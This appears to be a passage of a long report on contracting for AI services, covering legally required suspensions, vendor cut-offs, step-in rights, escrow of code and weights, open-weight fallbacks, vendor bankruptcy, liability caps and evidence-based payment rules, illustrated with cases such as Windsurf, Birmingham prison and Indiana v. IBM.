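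The duty to suspend does not apply yet. The delay the Commission proposed in November 2025 became law on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, a category that probably includes the hospital's sepsis model.

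A system already on the EU market before the December 2027 date comes under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline, which the original Act set at August 2030. A company that bought a hiring tool in 2026 might therefore have no legal duty to suspend it in 2028, unless the vendor had substantially modified it. Without a contract clause requiring notice of changes, the company could hardly know whether the vendor had done so.

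The Act requires the deployer to stop using the system but does not release it from paying. A buyer in Europe should add a term under which the fee stops whenever the law requires a suspension. Without such a term, withholding the fee may breach the contract and give the vendor a reason to cut the buyer off.

### When the vendor cuts the buyer off

A vendor can also suspend service on its own by refusing the buyer's requests. The standard terms allow this on grounds ranging from the buyer's conduct, such as suspected misuse, to events the buyer cannot influence, such as a rise in the vendor's costs.

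Windsurf makes a programming tool that runs on other companies' models. In June 2025 its chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic was withdrawing nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for several Claude models with less than five days' notice. The reasons were unrelated to the conduct of Windsurf's users. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy the company, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." He also mentioned a shortage of computing power.

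Windsurf survived because its product already worked with several models. It bought some capacity from other hosts, let customers use their own Anthropic accounts and lowered its price for Google's Gemini. The OpenAI deal collapsed, another company bought Windsurf in July, and Claude returned about six weeks after Anthropic cut Windsurf's access. The contract is not public, so it is unclear which clause Anthropic relied on.

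Microsoft's action against an Israeli military intelligence unit shows why buyers should not try to ban vendor suspensions altogether. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and its partners reported that the unit, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company reviewed its business records, without reading the customer's data, and found support for parts of the report. Seven weeks after publication, it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. According to the *Guardian*, the unit had by then moved the data elsewhere. A customer with warning and another host can keep operating through a suspension, whether or not the suspension is justified.

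Government orders can also lead a vendor to cut off a customer. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported in May that he had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court as a whole, but acknowledged a process that ended with the sanctioned official being disconnected. The two accounts leave some doubt about who disconnected him, but in both the sanctions were the cause.

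Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, had more success. After the EU sanctioned it in July 2025, Microsoft shut off its email and other services. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court and signed up with an Indian email provider. Microsoft restored the services within about a week, before the court had ruled. Nayara could argue that European sanctions did not bind a contract performed in India, but Microsoft, as an American company, must obey American sanctions.

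### Limiting the vendor's right

| Term | What it helps against | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days' notice and a chance to cure | A sudden commercial cut, as at Windsurf | A legal ban that applies at once |
| A closed list of grounds | Suspension because costs have risen | A wrongful claim that a listed ground applies |
| Suspension of the offending account only | One employee's misuse shutting down a hospital | A problem that affects the whole service |
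| Continued service during a dispute | Pressure in an argument over fees | A cut-off by the vendor's own supplier |
| A duty to contest government orders | Hasty compliance with a doubtful order | The outage before a court decides |

Federal buyers already have some of these terms. GSA's 2018 rule bars schedule vendors from unilaterally suspending the government's rights, except as the contract allows. A vendor that thinks an agency is in breach must use the official disputes process and keep performing.

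GSA's March draft would have gone further, giving the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI system for the length of the contract and barring the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies. By June GSA had dropped the ban on refusals and limited the licence to the purposes of the contract, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. Even the March version would have given agencies only legal permission to use the model, which would still have run on servers the vendor controlled. Contract wording alone therefore could not easily settle the Pentagon's fear of losing access mid-operation.

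The best-known promise to resist government orders came from Microsoft in April 2025, shortly before the news about Khan's email. Its president, Brad Smith, said it would go to court against any order to halt its cloud services in Europe, and would write that commitment into its contracts with European governments and the Commission. Microsoft also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland. The pledge gives governments a claim if Microsoft complies with an order without challenging it in court. But a company cannot lawfully promise to defy sanctions in force in its home country, and unless a judge suspends the order, the customer has no service while the case runs.

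The supply chain weakens all of these terms. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs but rents the underlying model under a click-through agreement it cannot negotiate. If the developer cuts that firm off, the department has a claim against a small company that did nothing wrong and has no model to supply. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement describes the major developers' terms as generally non-negotiable, though GSA got OpenAI to change some of its terms.

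### Can the buyer enforce the limits?

A buyer notices a complete cut-off immediately. But if the vendor only reduces capacity, so that requests slow down or fail at busy times, the buyer may mistake this for an ordinary technical fault unless it logs response times and errors.

The buyer can use the logs to prove that the service stopped, but not to show whether the vendor had good grounds. Under Anthropic's terms, a reasonable belief is enough to suspend service, and the vendor holds the evidence for that belief. The contract can require the vendor to give written reasons within 24 hours and make failure to do so a breach.

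Only the vendor or a court can restore the service. Nayara was a large company with lawyers ready to file within days, but a clinic would more likely wait for damages, up to the usual cap. For a small buyer, a prepared replacement is more useful than a strict clause. The $12,000 standby tool is easier to justify because it covers the vendor's cut-offs and outages as well as the clinic's own suspensions.

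The replacement has to be independent of the company that might withdraw. Buying Claude through Amazon instead of directly protects a clinic if its account with Anthropic fails. It may not help if Anthropic objects to the clinic itself, because the terms on AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* include a separate agreement between the customer and Anthropic.

An integrator can spread the cost of a spare model over all its customers. GitLab, which sells tools for software developers, continuously evaluates proprietary and open-source models and validates each one before its products use it, according to its *AI Continuity Plan*. The hospital can ask its dictation vendor to do the same. The vendor should also run the hospital's recordings through the spare model every few months and send the scores, so that the safety committee can approve the model before anyone needs it.

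## Stepping in, escrow and running the model without the vendor

A spare model lets a hospital carry on when its vendor fails, but the doctors then have to use a different tool. A step-in right is meant to keep the original service going by letting the buyer, or a company it hires, run it for a time and then hand it back. British governments have taken over a prison and several train companies in roughly this way. To do the same with a rented AI model, the buyer would have to run a model it has never had a copy of.

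### The British template

The Cabinet Office's *Model Services Contract* (2023) is a UK government template for complex services worth more than £20 million, including IT. Clause 28 sets out how a public body may step in.

The newer edition, Find Tender's *Model Services Contract* (2025), lets the public body step in only on one of six grounds. Two concern the supplier's failure: an event serious enough to end the contract, such as insolvency, and a breach that materially holds up the service. The other four can arise without any fault by the supplier. They are an emergency, advice from a regulator that stepping in is necessary, a serious risk to people, property or the environment, and a statutory duty to act. A public hospital with this contract could therefore take over a dangerous system without proving a breach.

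The public body then sends a notice stating what it will take over, why, from when, for how long, and whether it needs access to the supplier's premises. The clause sets no minimum notice period or maximum duration. If the public body brings in another company, the supplier may require that company to sign a confidentiality undertaking.

While the public body is in control, it pays the usual charges minus what the takeover costs it. If the charges are £100,000 a month and the takeover costs the public body £70,000 a month, the supplier receives £30,000. The supplier normally pays its own costs, but it can reclaim reasonable extra expenses if the takeover followed an emergency or a regulator's advice. In the safety and statutory cases, it can reclaim them only if its own breach was not the main cause. If the takeover damages another service that the supplier still runs, the supplier can ask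 for a price adjustment.

The public body sets a date for handing the service back. The supplier must submit a plan for resuming the service at least 20 working days before that date, and the public body may keep running it until satisfied that the supplier can do so.

As a milder remedy, the template also lets the public body make the supplier appoint and pay for a remedial adviser, who is an outside expert. The supplier must follow the adviser's reasonable recommendations once the public body approves them. In return, the public body gives up, for 60 working days, its right to terminate over the problem that led to the appointment.

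Clause 28 does not require the supplier's staff to take orders from the public body, and it grants no software licence. Other parts of the contract partly make up for this. According to the Cabinet Office's *Model Services Contract Guidance* (2025), the supplier must keep a "virtual library" of operating procedures, staff lists, licences and subcontracts, which covers much of what a new operator would need. Key subcontractors must also accept the step-in clause, unless the public body agrees to leave it out. An integrator that builds on a large developer's model would almost certainly ask for that exception.

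### Birmingham prison

G4S, the company from the tagging contracts, also ran Birmingham prison under a 15-year contract that began in 2011. The prison never fully recovered from a riot in December 2016. Officials described what followed in the Justice Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018). G4S closed a wing in November 2017, which cost it about £150,000 a month. The prison service sent formal improvement notices only in March 2018. By July it had assigned an experienced governor, Paul Newton, to the project so that he could take over if necessary.

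In August, inspectors found the prison in an "appalling state", and on 20 August the Ministry of Justice stepped in under the contract and the Criminal Justice Act 1991. It installed Newton, sent 30 extra officers and took 300 places out of use.

The ministry planned a six-month takeover, extended it in February 2019, and decided in April not to return the prison. G4S's staff became public employees on 1 July, a little over ten months after the takeover began. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Birmingham prison contract ended* (2019), G4S paid £9.9 million for the extra cost and some essential maintenance. The head of the prison service put the contract at about £24 million a year, so the settlement was nearly half of the normal charges for those ten months.

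The ministry could recover the money easily because it was still paying G4S. A minister told the House of Commons that the ministry would withhold payments to cover the cost (Parallel Parliament, 2018). G4S agreed to pay, but in December the two sides were still working out which costs counted, such as those of holding displaced prisoners elsewhere.

The ministry could also draw experienced staff from the prison service's 104 prisons, whereas G4S had only five other prisons to borrow from. Hansard (2019) records the ministry's conclusion that G4S could not make the improvements alone.

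The ministry had been slow to use its milder rights. The contract allowed it to declare cells unfit and withhold payment for them, but the ministry had never withdrawn cell certificates before 2018. When a new contracts manager proposed withdrawing 300, G4S disputed his right to do so. The head of the prison service explained that the system was short of places. Like the power plant that needs the mine's coal, the ministry depended on its supplier, because every cell it rejected left it with a prisoner to house.

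### Train operators

Britain's rail takeovers were quicker because a replacement operator already existed. The government has a statutory duty to provide an "operator of last resort" if a private franchise can't run its trains (National Audit Office, 2021), and a state-owned company, DfT OLR Holdings, filled that role.

In 2018 the East Coast rail franchise, owned by Stagecoach and Virgin, was failing and had cost its owners £186 million. The Department for Transport's *Short Term Intercity East Coast Train Operator 2018 Options Assessment Report* compared a short new contract for the same operator with a transfer to the publicly owned company. The department chose the transfer, which took effect in June.

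The public company took over Northern in March 2020 and Southeastern in October 2021. The Southeastern transfer followed the discovery that the operator had not declared significant revenue, according to the encyclopaedia entry *DfT Operator*. In May 2023 the government gave 17 days' public notice before transferring TransPennine Express to the company. DfT OLR Holdings' *Annual Report & Accounts 22/23* (2023) describes the company as being in "constant readiness".

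In these cases the government replaced the operator after its contract ended, whereas a step-in leaves the contract in force. They still show what a takeover needs. Leasing companies own most British trains and Network Rail owns the track, so the outgoing operator held little that the government lacked. Drivers and station staff moved to the new employer and kept the same jobs.

Private firms have rarely regained control. The public company was meant to return the operators to them, but all four were still under public control in 2026, when the company, now called DFTO, had nine operators (DFTO, 2026). Government policy has since turned towards public ownership, which accounts for the newer transfers and makes a return unlikely. The East Coast line went back to private hands in 2015 after an earlier rescue, but the Stagecoach and Virgin venture that took it over failed three years later.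 A buyer that steps in should probably plan for a permanent change of operator.

### Why IT clients rarely step in

Lawyers who write outsourcing contracts generally think clients hardly ever use step-in rights, although nobody seems to publish a count. The prison and railway examples may help explain why step-in is so rare in IT.

The ministry could take over one building, but an IT supplier usually runs many clients' systems on the same machines with the same staff, so one client can't take over its share without affecting the others. A client that outsourced its computing has often transferred the people who knew how to run it to the supplier, so it has no equivalent of the 104 public prisons.

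Stepping in also exposes the buyer to blame, because if the system fails again during the takeover, the supplier can argue that the buyer broke it. The British template bars a public body from stepping in if the supplier can show that the public body caused the failure, and in a complicated system the supplier can often make a plausible case. The buyer can usually appoint an adviser, claim a price reduction or start looking for another supplier instead, all of which are less risky.

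### What a hosted model would require

To take over a hosted model, a buyer would need its weights, enough computing power, and serving software that loads the weights and distributes requests among processors. It would also need the integrator's product, including the instructions the product sends to the model, and engineers who can run everything.

Engineers cost more than machines. The single server from the earlier notice example, at $24 an hour, costs about $210,000 a year to run continuously. Covering every hour of the week takes about five engineers, allowing for holidays, and at $150,000 each they cost $750,000 a year. A clinic that pays $60,000 a year for dictation can't afford this alone, but 50 clinics that shared the server and engineers would pay about $19,000 each.

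The prison service and the public rail company can also use the same standby capacity for many sites. No such organisation exists for closed AI models, because the developers would have to give it their weights.

*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) cites a common estimate that running, maintaining and improving an application accounts for 60 to 80% of its lifetime cost. A buyer that receives the vendor's code or weights would also take on most of this work.

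The table compares four ways to prepare.

| Arrangement | What the buyer can get | What it still needs | If the vendor will not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code in escrow | The integrator's program | A model, machines, engineers | The escrow agent releases the code |
| Model weights in escrow | The exact model version | Machines, engineers, security fixes | The agent releases the weights, if the developer ever deposited them |
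| Vendor's model on the buyer's machines | A running copy | Updates and a continuing licence | The copy may work until the licence ends |
| Open-weight fallback | A published model that several hosts can run | Its own templates and approval | No effect |

### Code and weights in escrow

In software escrow, a neutral agent keeps a copy of the vendor's source code and releases it to the buyer if a stated event occurs, such as the vendor ending support for the product. British government contracts still use escrow. For example, the Ministry of Defence's *Model Services Contract* (2025) with IBM has a schedule of escrow terms.

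Escrow suits software that the buyer runs on its own computers, because a new programmer can repair it from the code. But the code in the hospital's dictation product sends each recording to a model on the developer's servers. If only the integrator failed, the hospital could open its own account with the developer and have a contractor run the released code. If the developer failed, the code would have no model to call.

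A deposit also goes out of date. If the integrator deposited its code in March and moved to a new model in June, the March copy may no longer work. The contract should require a new deposit after each major release and a yearly test in which an outsider rebuilds the service using only the deposited material. The deposit is incomplete if the outsider needs help from the vendor's engineers.

Depositing model weights is technically simple. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. But anyone who steals the file has the model, so a developer has strong reasons to refuse a deposit for one customer.

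In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise gives customers no access to the weights and ends if the company closes, which is when they would most need an escrow agent.

Microsoft plans to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland, which is the most ambitious public example of escrow for a hosted service. European partners would have the legal right to use that code if a court forced Microsoft to suspend its services. Microsoft pointed to arrangements already under way with Bleu in France and Delos Cloud in Germany, two companies set up to run its technology in local data centres.

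Unlike ordinary escrow, Microsoft's plan names possible operators and gives them rights before an emergency. Nobody has publicly shown that a partner could run a service of that size for long without Microsoft's engineers. The promise covers code, but Microsoft did not explain whether it extends to the weights of AI models, some of which come from OpenAI.

### The vendor's model on the buyer's machines

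Some buyers avoid the need to step in by running the vendor's model themselves from the start. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year deal to base Apple's next models on Google's Gemini. They said Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple devices and on Apple's own servers, known as Private Cloud Compute. Bloomberg had earlier reported a price of about $1 billion a year.

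On those terms, Apple can see its own logs, and Google can't switch off Apple's servers. The companies have not published what happens to the models when the deal ends. If the licence expires with the contract, Apple would still own the machines but would no longer be allowed to run the model.

Google also sells a version of Gemini that runs in customers' own data centres, including ones with no internet connection. This helps a defence ministry or a large bank more than a clinic, which would have to buy the hardware and hire people to maintain it. The customer still depends on Google for new versions and security fixes.

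Writing the rest of the software in-house does not remove the dependence either. Klotz argues that a company that builds its own applications with AI coding agents owns the code but still relies on an outside provider's AI to develop it. His argument is conceptual, and he doesn't measure how much companies lose when that provider withdraws.

### An open-weight fallback

With an open-weight model, the buyer doesn't have to wait for an escrow release event, because it can download the model today. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, whose copyright permission is irrevocable as long as the user follows its terms. Several hosting companies can run the same weights and charge by use, so a clinic doesn't need its own server. If one host fails, the clinic can move to another and keep the same version.

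A vendor that releases one model's weights may not release the next model's. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights (Xu, Wang and colleagues, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, 2026). A buyer could keep using the old Llama but would fall behind as newer models came out.

The fallback will also behave differently from the main model. Staff learn which instructions work on the model they use every day, and some of that knowledge is useless on another. Xu and colleagues study this kind of learning in a theoretical model where a developer sets its fee and decides how much to disclose, a company adapts the developer's model for its users, and a rival model arrives later. The more the company learns about the first model, the easier it is to stay, but anything the developer discloses makes the rival easier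 to adopt as well.

The developer's best strategy depends on how much the customer learns. If the customer learns little, the developer discloses everything, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave later. If the customer learns more, the developer keeps the fee high and restricts disclosure to retain the customer. If the customer learns a great deal, the developer lowers the fee and discloses only part of the information, because experience now keeps the customer from leaving.

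Legislators might therefore require full openness to make fallbacks easier, but in the economic model this can backfire. A developer that can no longer keep its customer has no reason to offer a low fee at the start, so the customer adapts less, and the early loss can exceed the later gain. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap. It can disappear if the customer can reuse its experience with another AI model. The paper has no data on how often either case occurs.

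Buyers can act on the last point without waiting for a law. The hospital can keep its test recordings, drug lists and note templates in ordinary files that work with any model. It can also send a small share of real dictations, say one in fifty, through the fallback, so doctors find its mistakes before they have to rely on it.

### When the vendor goes bankrupt

Builder.ai, a Microsoft-backed London company that promised to build customers' apps with the help of AI, entered insolvency in May 2025. A lender had reportedly taken $37 million from its accounts, leaving about $5 million. Customers who held their own source code could hire another developer, but the rest had a claim against a company that could barely pay its staff. Press coverage focused on the company's debts and inflated sales figures, so it is unclear how many customers recovered their work.

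Customers may have to pay to keep a hosted service running after its vendor fails. When the British IT company 2e2 collapsed in early 2013, its administrators asked data-centre customers for nearly £1 million to keep the machines running, with larger customers asked for £40,000 and smaller ones for £4,000. The customers had little choice, because their data was in the data centres. Another company, Daisy, bought the data-centre business within weeks.

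When a vendor files for bankruptcy in the US, an automatic stay prevents customers from taking control of its property without the court's permission. The stay would probably apply to a step-in right over the vendor's servers. Bankruptcy law also mostly disregards clauses that end or change a contract simply because one side has gone bankrupt. Buyers are therefore better off tying the release of escrowed code to an event such as 48 hours without service than to the bankruptcy filing.

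If a bankrupt vendor rejects a licence of intellectual property, Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code lets the customer keep using that property as it stood at the filing, provided it continues to pay royalties. The customer may also enforce a related escrow agreement. The section covers trade secrets, so it probably covers model weights. But the customer can't force the vendor to keep hosting or updating the product, and a customer that only had access to a website may have no licence to keep. The contract should therefore license the code to the customer from the first day, even if the code is to be delivered later.

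British law is more favourable to buyers on insolvency triggers. Since 2020 it has stopped most suppliers from ending a contract because the customer has become insolvent, but it does not stop customers from acting when a supplier becomes insolvent. The trigger in the government's template should therefore be enforceable, although an administrator would control the supplier's premises and staff.

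The template's guidance puts more weight on early warning. Suppliers must confirm every year that they are not in financial distress, and must have an insolvency plan separate from their disaster plan. The Cabinet Office advises public bodies to look beyond credit ratings. A buyer that learns of trouble months in advance can copy its data and test a replacement while the vendor's engineers are still available to help.

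Bankruptcy can also put customers' data up for sale. Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot. The company said in December that a buyer had won its platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The buyer will also get user data, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

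US law gives consumers some protection in such sales. If the sale would breach the company's privacy policy, the court must appoint an ombudsman to examine the sale before approving it. The rule protects information that individuals gave when buying something for personal or household use, so it would probably not cover a hospital's dictations. A business customer should get similar protection from a contract that keeps the data its property and requires the vendor to delete it on request. The customer should also keep its own copy.

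### Which preparations would work

A buyer will see an outage at once, but a vendor's financial trouble may stay hidden until its last weeks. The Los Angeles schools learned how weak their chatbot vendor's finances were only when the vendor ran out of money. Requiring a vendor to report missed loan payments or a cash balance below three months' costs would give the buyer time to react.

A trigger is easiest to prove when it is a set number of hours without service. One such as "unable to support the product" invites a dispute, because a vendor with only two engineers left could argue that it still provides support. The prison inspectors at Birmingham gave the ministry outside evidence that G4S could hardly contest. An AI buyer could get similar evidence by naming an independent tester in the contract.

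Buyers can't rely on most step-in rights over a hosted model, because using those rights requires the vendor's help. Escrow avoids this problem only if an outsider has already rebuilt the service from the deposit.

For small buyers, whether to maintain a fallback depends on cost. Suppose a clinic spends $5,000 a year testing an open-weight fallback and keeping its templates current. In the earlier example, six weeks without dictation cost ten doctors $30,000 in extra typing. If the fallback avoids nearly all of that, it pays for itself once the yearly chance of a six-week outage exceeds about one in six. An integrator with 50 clinics could test one fallback for all of them, which would lower the break-even chance to a fraction of a percent. The clinic would then depend on the integrator staying in business, so it should ask for copies of the fallback's templates and test results.

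## Service credits, damages and liability caps

Switching to a fallback stops the harm but does not pay for the damage already done. Suppose the hospital's dictation tool wrote wrong doses into patient records for a month before anyone noticed. Staff now have to check thousands of notes, and some patients may sue. Hopkins and colleagues separate repair, which corrects a harm, from reparation, which compensates for it. Most financial terms offer only compensation, so a hospital that also wants the vendor's engineers to help correct the records has to ask for that.

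### From credits to caps

A service level is a measurable promise, such as keeping the tool available for 99.9% of each month, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in thirty days. If the vendor misses it, the buyer gets a service credit, which is a price reduction set in the contract. Buyers usually have to claim the credit by a deadline, and many contracts make it their only remedy for the missed service level.

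A contract can fix the damages for any breach in advance, for example at £1,000 for every day a project runs late. Lawyers call these liquidated damages. The buyer has to prove the breach but not how much it lost. American courts generally enforce the sum if it was a reasonable forecast of the loss. English courts enforce it unless it is out of all proportion to the buyer's interest in getting what the vendor promised.

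General damages have no agreed sum. The buyer must prove the breach, the loss and that the breach caused the loss. Contracts divide losses into direct ones, such as the cost of a replacement service, and indirect or "consequential" ones, such as business lost while the service was down. Vendors commonly exclude liability for indirect losses.

To use an indemnity, the buyer needs to show only that an outsider's claim fits the wording, though it normally has to report the claim promptly and let the vendor run the defence. Anthropic's and OpenAI's intellectual property indemnities would cover a hospital if a publisher sued it over copied text, but not if a patient sued it over a wrong dose.

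A single liability cap usually covers all of these payments, with exceptions such as fraud. Some contracts set a separate, higher cap for data leaks.

### Who bears a loss of $8 million

Suppose a buyer pays its vendor $1 million a year, and a bad update from the vendor causes the buyer a loss of $8 million. Assume the buyer can prove everything and the whole loss is direct.

| Term that applies | Vendor pays | Buyer bears |
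|---|---|---|
| 5% credit on one month's fee, as the only remedy | $4,167 | $7,995,833 |
| Cap at twelve months' fees | $1 million | $7 million |
| Cap at three years' fees | $3 million | $5 million |
| No cap | $8 million, if the vendor has it | Only its own legal costs |

The credit covers about 0.05% of the loss. It is also a weak deterrent, because a vendor that saves $8,000 a month by running a cheaper model comes out ahead even if it pays the credit every time. If the $1 million cap applies instead, a buyer with a 60% chance of winning and $400,000 in legal costs can expect to net about $200,000.

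If $6 million of an $8 million loss were lost profits, an exclusion of indirect losses would leave the buyer only $2 million to claim, even without a cap.

Caps also weaken the vendor's incentive to be careful. If $400,000 of extra testing would cut the yearly chance of the failure from 25% to 5%, it would prevent an average of $1.6 million a year in losses. But the vendor never pays more than $1 million, so it would save only $200,000 and would skip the testing. A cap at three years' fees would raise the saving to $600,000 and make the testing worthwhile for the vendor. Having three customers of the same size on the same model would have the same effect, so a vendor with many customers has better incentives than a single contract suggests.

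An integrator can owe the buyer more than it can recover from the model's developer. If it pays the developer $200,000 a year under the same kind of cap, it can recover at most $200,000 of the $1 million it owes the buyer, and a small firm may not have the other $800,000.

### Why accuracy makes a poor service level

Uptime suits a service level because both sides can count the minutes. Even with an agreed accuracy test, the parties can argue about whether "10 mg" for "ten milligrams" is a mistake. Accuracy scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to the vendor. If a hospital using a dictation tool opens a cardiology clinic, its doctors will dictate drug names that the tool has rarely processed.

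Chance adds to the difficulty. If a vendor promises 95% accuracy on 300 test recordings each month, a tool that really is 95% accurate in the long run will still miss the target in more than four months out of ten. If the credit applies only below 92%, the vendor of that tool pays in about one month in a hundred, but a vendor whose tool has slipped to 93% avoids paying about four times in five.

### Payment tied to a running test

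A buyer can make better use of the same recordings by adding up the evidence from month to month. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows how to base payment on that running total. The paper assumes that a vendor can secretly send requests to a cheaper model and that the customer sees only whether each result passes a check. The customer may also leave at any time, so some obvious payment rules fail.

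One such rule is to pay for each success. Velasevic and colleagues take figures from a public leaderboard of programming tasks, where Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% at a cost of 27.03 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50% at a cost of 8.05. If those are costs per attempt, and the customer leaves after one success, the vendor spends about 44 on average with Opus and 16 with Sonnet. The payment is the same either way, so the vendor uses Sonnet. Paying a large sum only for a perfect record also fails, because a customer who leaves after the first failure never has to pay, so the vendor has no reason to spend money on quality.

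The solution compares how likely the whole record would be under each model. The customer pays a fixed amount if the record is at least as likely under the good model, and nothing otherwise. With the leaderboard figures, the vendor would need at least six successes in ten tasks to be paid.

The payment has to be large when the models are hard to tell apart. For a single task, the vendor would need to be promised about 172 for a success, more than six times what Opus costs to run, because the better model raises the chance of success by only 11 percentage points. The models are easier to tell apart with evidence from many tasks.

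A second version suits buyers who do not know how often each model succeeds. The contract states a quality level, and the buyer keeps an evidence score that starts at 1. If the vendor promises 95% accuracy, the hospital could multiply the score by 0.9 for every correct recording and by 2.9 for every wrong one, and withhold payment if the score is above 20 when it settles the account. With 100 recordings, it would withhold payment if 12 or more were wrong. A vendor that keeps its promise has at most a 5% chance of losing the payment, no matter when the hospital chooses to settle.

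Velasevic and colleagues also tested a contract that targets Claude Sonnet 4.5 and uses Sonnet 3.7 as the cheap alternative. Based on the leaderboard's figures, the contract would make Sonnet 4.5 more profitable for the vendor than any other Claude model listed. This result is calculated from a 50-task benchmark, and the experiment did not test how vendors would respond to such a contract. The paper also assumes that the customer has enough bargaining power to propose the payment rule, which a clinic does not have. A large integrator could try it with its developer, or a group of hospitals could propose it together.

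### Penalties that nobody collects

Clear penalties can go uncollected when courts are slow. Italy required its public works contracts to include a late-delivery penalty of 0.03% to 0.1% of the price per day, up to 10% in total. The public buyer could deduct it from the payment. Contractors still finished about 85% of 40,521 works from 2000 to 2006 late, and the average delay was 153 days.

A contractor that objects to a deduction can sue, and the buyer then has to pay for a defence. Suppose a contract worth €300,000, about the middle of the Italian range, has a penalty of €300 a day, capped at €30,000. If the court cancels a third of such penalties by mistake, the buyer expects to keep €200 a day, so a €15,000 defence is worthwhile only after 75 days of delay. A contractor that knows this can safely be two months late. If a slow court doubles the cost of the defence to €30,000, defending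 is never worthwhile, because the buyer expects to keep at most €20,000.

The Italian records support this account, though the measured effect is small. Civil trials lasted 889 days on average and varied widely between provinces and years. After controlling for the public buyer, the year, and the size and type of work, trials that lasted 294 days longer were associated with about 7 more days of delay, an increase of 5%. The link was stronger for larger contracts, and differences in local corruption did not explain it. It is significant only when the estimate lets the effect taper off as trials get longer, rather than assuming a straight line.

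Buyers in provinces with slow courts also held back a slightly larger share of the price until the work was finished. A company buying AI services can do something similar by paying after each month of service instead of a year in advance.

Another substitute is to make lateness or poor quality count against a supplier in the next tender. A large Italian utility began scoring its suppliers this way, and their compliance with its checks rose sharply. The threat works only if the buyer will have more contracts to award and the supplier wants them.

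### What three lawsuits recovered

| Dispute | Sums claimed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana v. IBM, over a welfare system | State: more than $170 million. IBM: more than $52 million | $78.2 million to the state in 2019, nine years after the suits began |
| Tata Consultancy Services v. Disclosure and Barring Service, over criminal record checks | Tata: just under £125 million. The Service: about £109 million | Just under £5 million to Tata in 2024, twelve years after the contract began |
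| Delta v. CrowdStrike, over a faulty update | About $500 million | In May 2025 a judge let most of the case proceed |

These disputes never settled, so they probably overstate how long an ordinary claim takes. They are still the best public evidence of how financial terms work when both sides contest a claim.

Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM in December 2006 to move welfare applications to call centres and the internet. Applicants faced long waits, and the state ended the contract in October 2009. According to the Indiana Supreme Court's *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016), the contract set detailed service levels for accuracy, but they were to start only when the system reached its final stage. It never did, so the strictest quality terms never applied. An AI buyer should have its accuracy terms apply from the first real use.

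IBM paid fixed damages for missing its deadlines. The trial judge treated these payments as a substitute for being on time, ruled in 2012 that IBM had not materially breached the contract, and awarded it about $62.7 million. Law360 (2012) reported that, according to IBM, he had rejected a $400 million claim by the state. That figure is much higher than the one in the state's complaint. The Indiana Supreme Court reversed the ruling on breach in 2016 because, under the contract, fixed damages did not limit the state's right to end it. Without that provision, paying the damages might have entitled IBM to be late.

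IBM blamed a recession and floods, but these excuses failed because it had never sent the notices that the contract required for either. It also relied on praise from officials, one of whom had given it mostly "9s and 10s out of 10" in a 2008 survey. The court gave this praise little weight, partly because IBM executives admitted that the state had reason to be dissatisfied in 2009.

A second trial judge then put the state's losses at $128 million. According to the Indiana Supreme Court's *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (2019), this was $125 million in direct damages and $3 million in consequential damages, exactly the contract's two caps. IBM kept a credit of $49.5 million for equipment and subcontracts the state had taken over. The state asked for another $36.5 million for 98 new employees and lost, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *COA upholds $78 million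 for state in IBM suit, awards IBM interest*. The state also argued that the higher cap should rise to the total fees it had paid, as The Indiana Lawyer's *Long-running IBM suit against state back before COA* reported, but lost. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *Int’l Bus. Machines Corp. v. State* (2019) summarises the last opinion, from October 2019.

One judge, Justice Slaughter, dissented on the damages. The state had replaced IBM's system with a more expensive one that put more staff in local offices, and he thought the extra cost was a consequential loss, subject to the $3 million cap. On his reading, the state would probably have ended up owing IBM money. A hospital that replaces a failed AI tool with human typists could face the same argument, so its contract should list the cost of any reasonable substitute as a direct loss.

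The Disclosure and Barring Service carries out criminal record checks in England and Wales. In 2012 it hired Tata Consultancy Services to run its paper-based process and build a digital one, which was years late. The contract entitled the Service to compensation for delays, but only if it first "promptly issue[d]" a report on what had gone wrong. It never did, so it lost £1.592 million in compensation. The Court of Appeal upheld that outcome in 2025, according to the law firm RPC's *Court of Appeal identifies key principles for contractual interpretation of conditions precedent* (2025).

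Both sides also struggled to prove cause. According to *Tata Consultancy Services Limited v Disclosure and Barring Service*, a page by Quadrant Chambers, which represented the Service, the judge let the Service seek ordinary damages for the longer delays but found it had not shown what Tata's delay had cost it. Tata could not show when its system would have been ready without the problems it blamed on the Service. The judge also rejected Tata's claim for expected savings because they were in substance lost profits, which the contract excluded.

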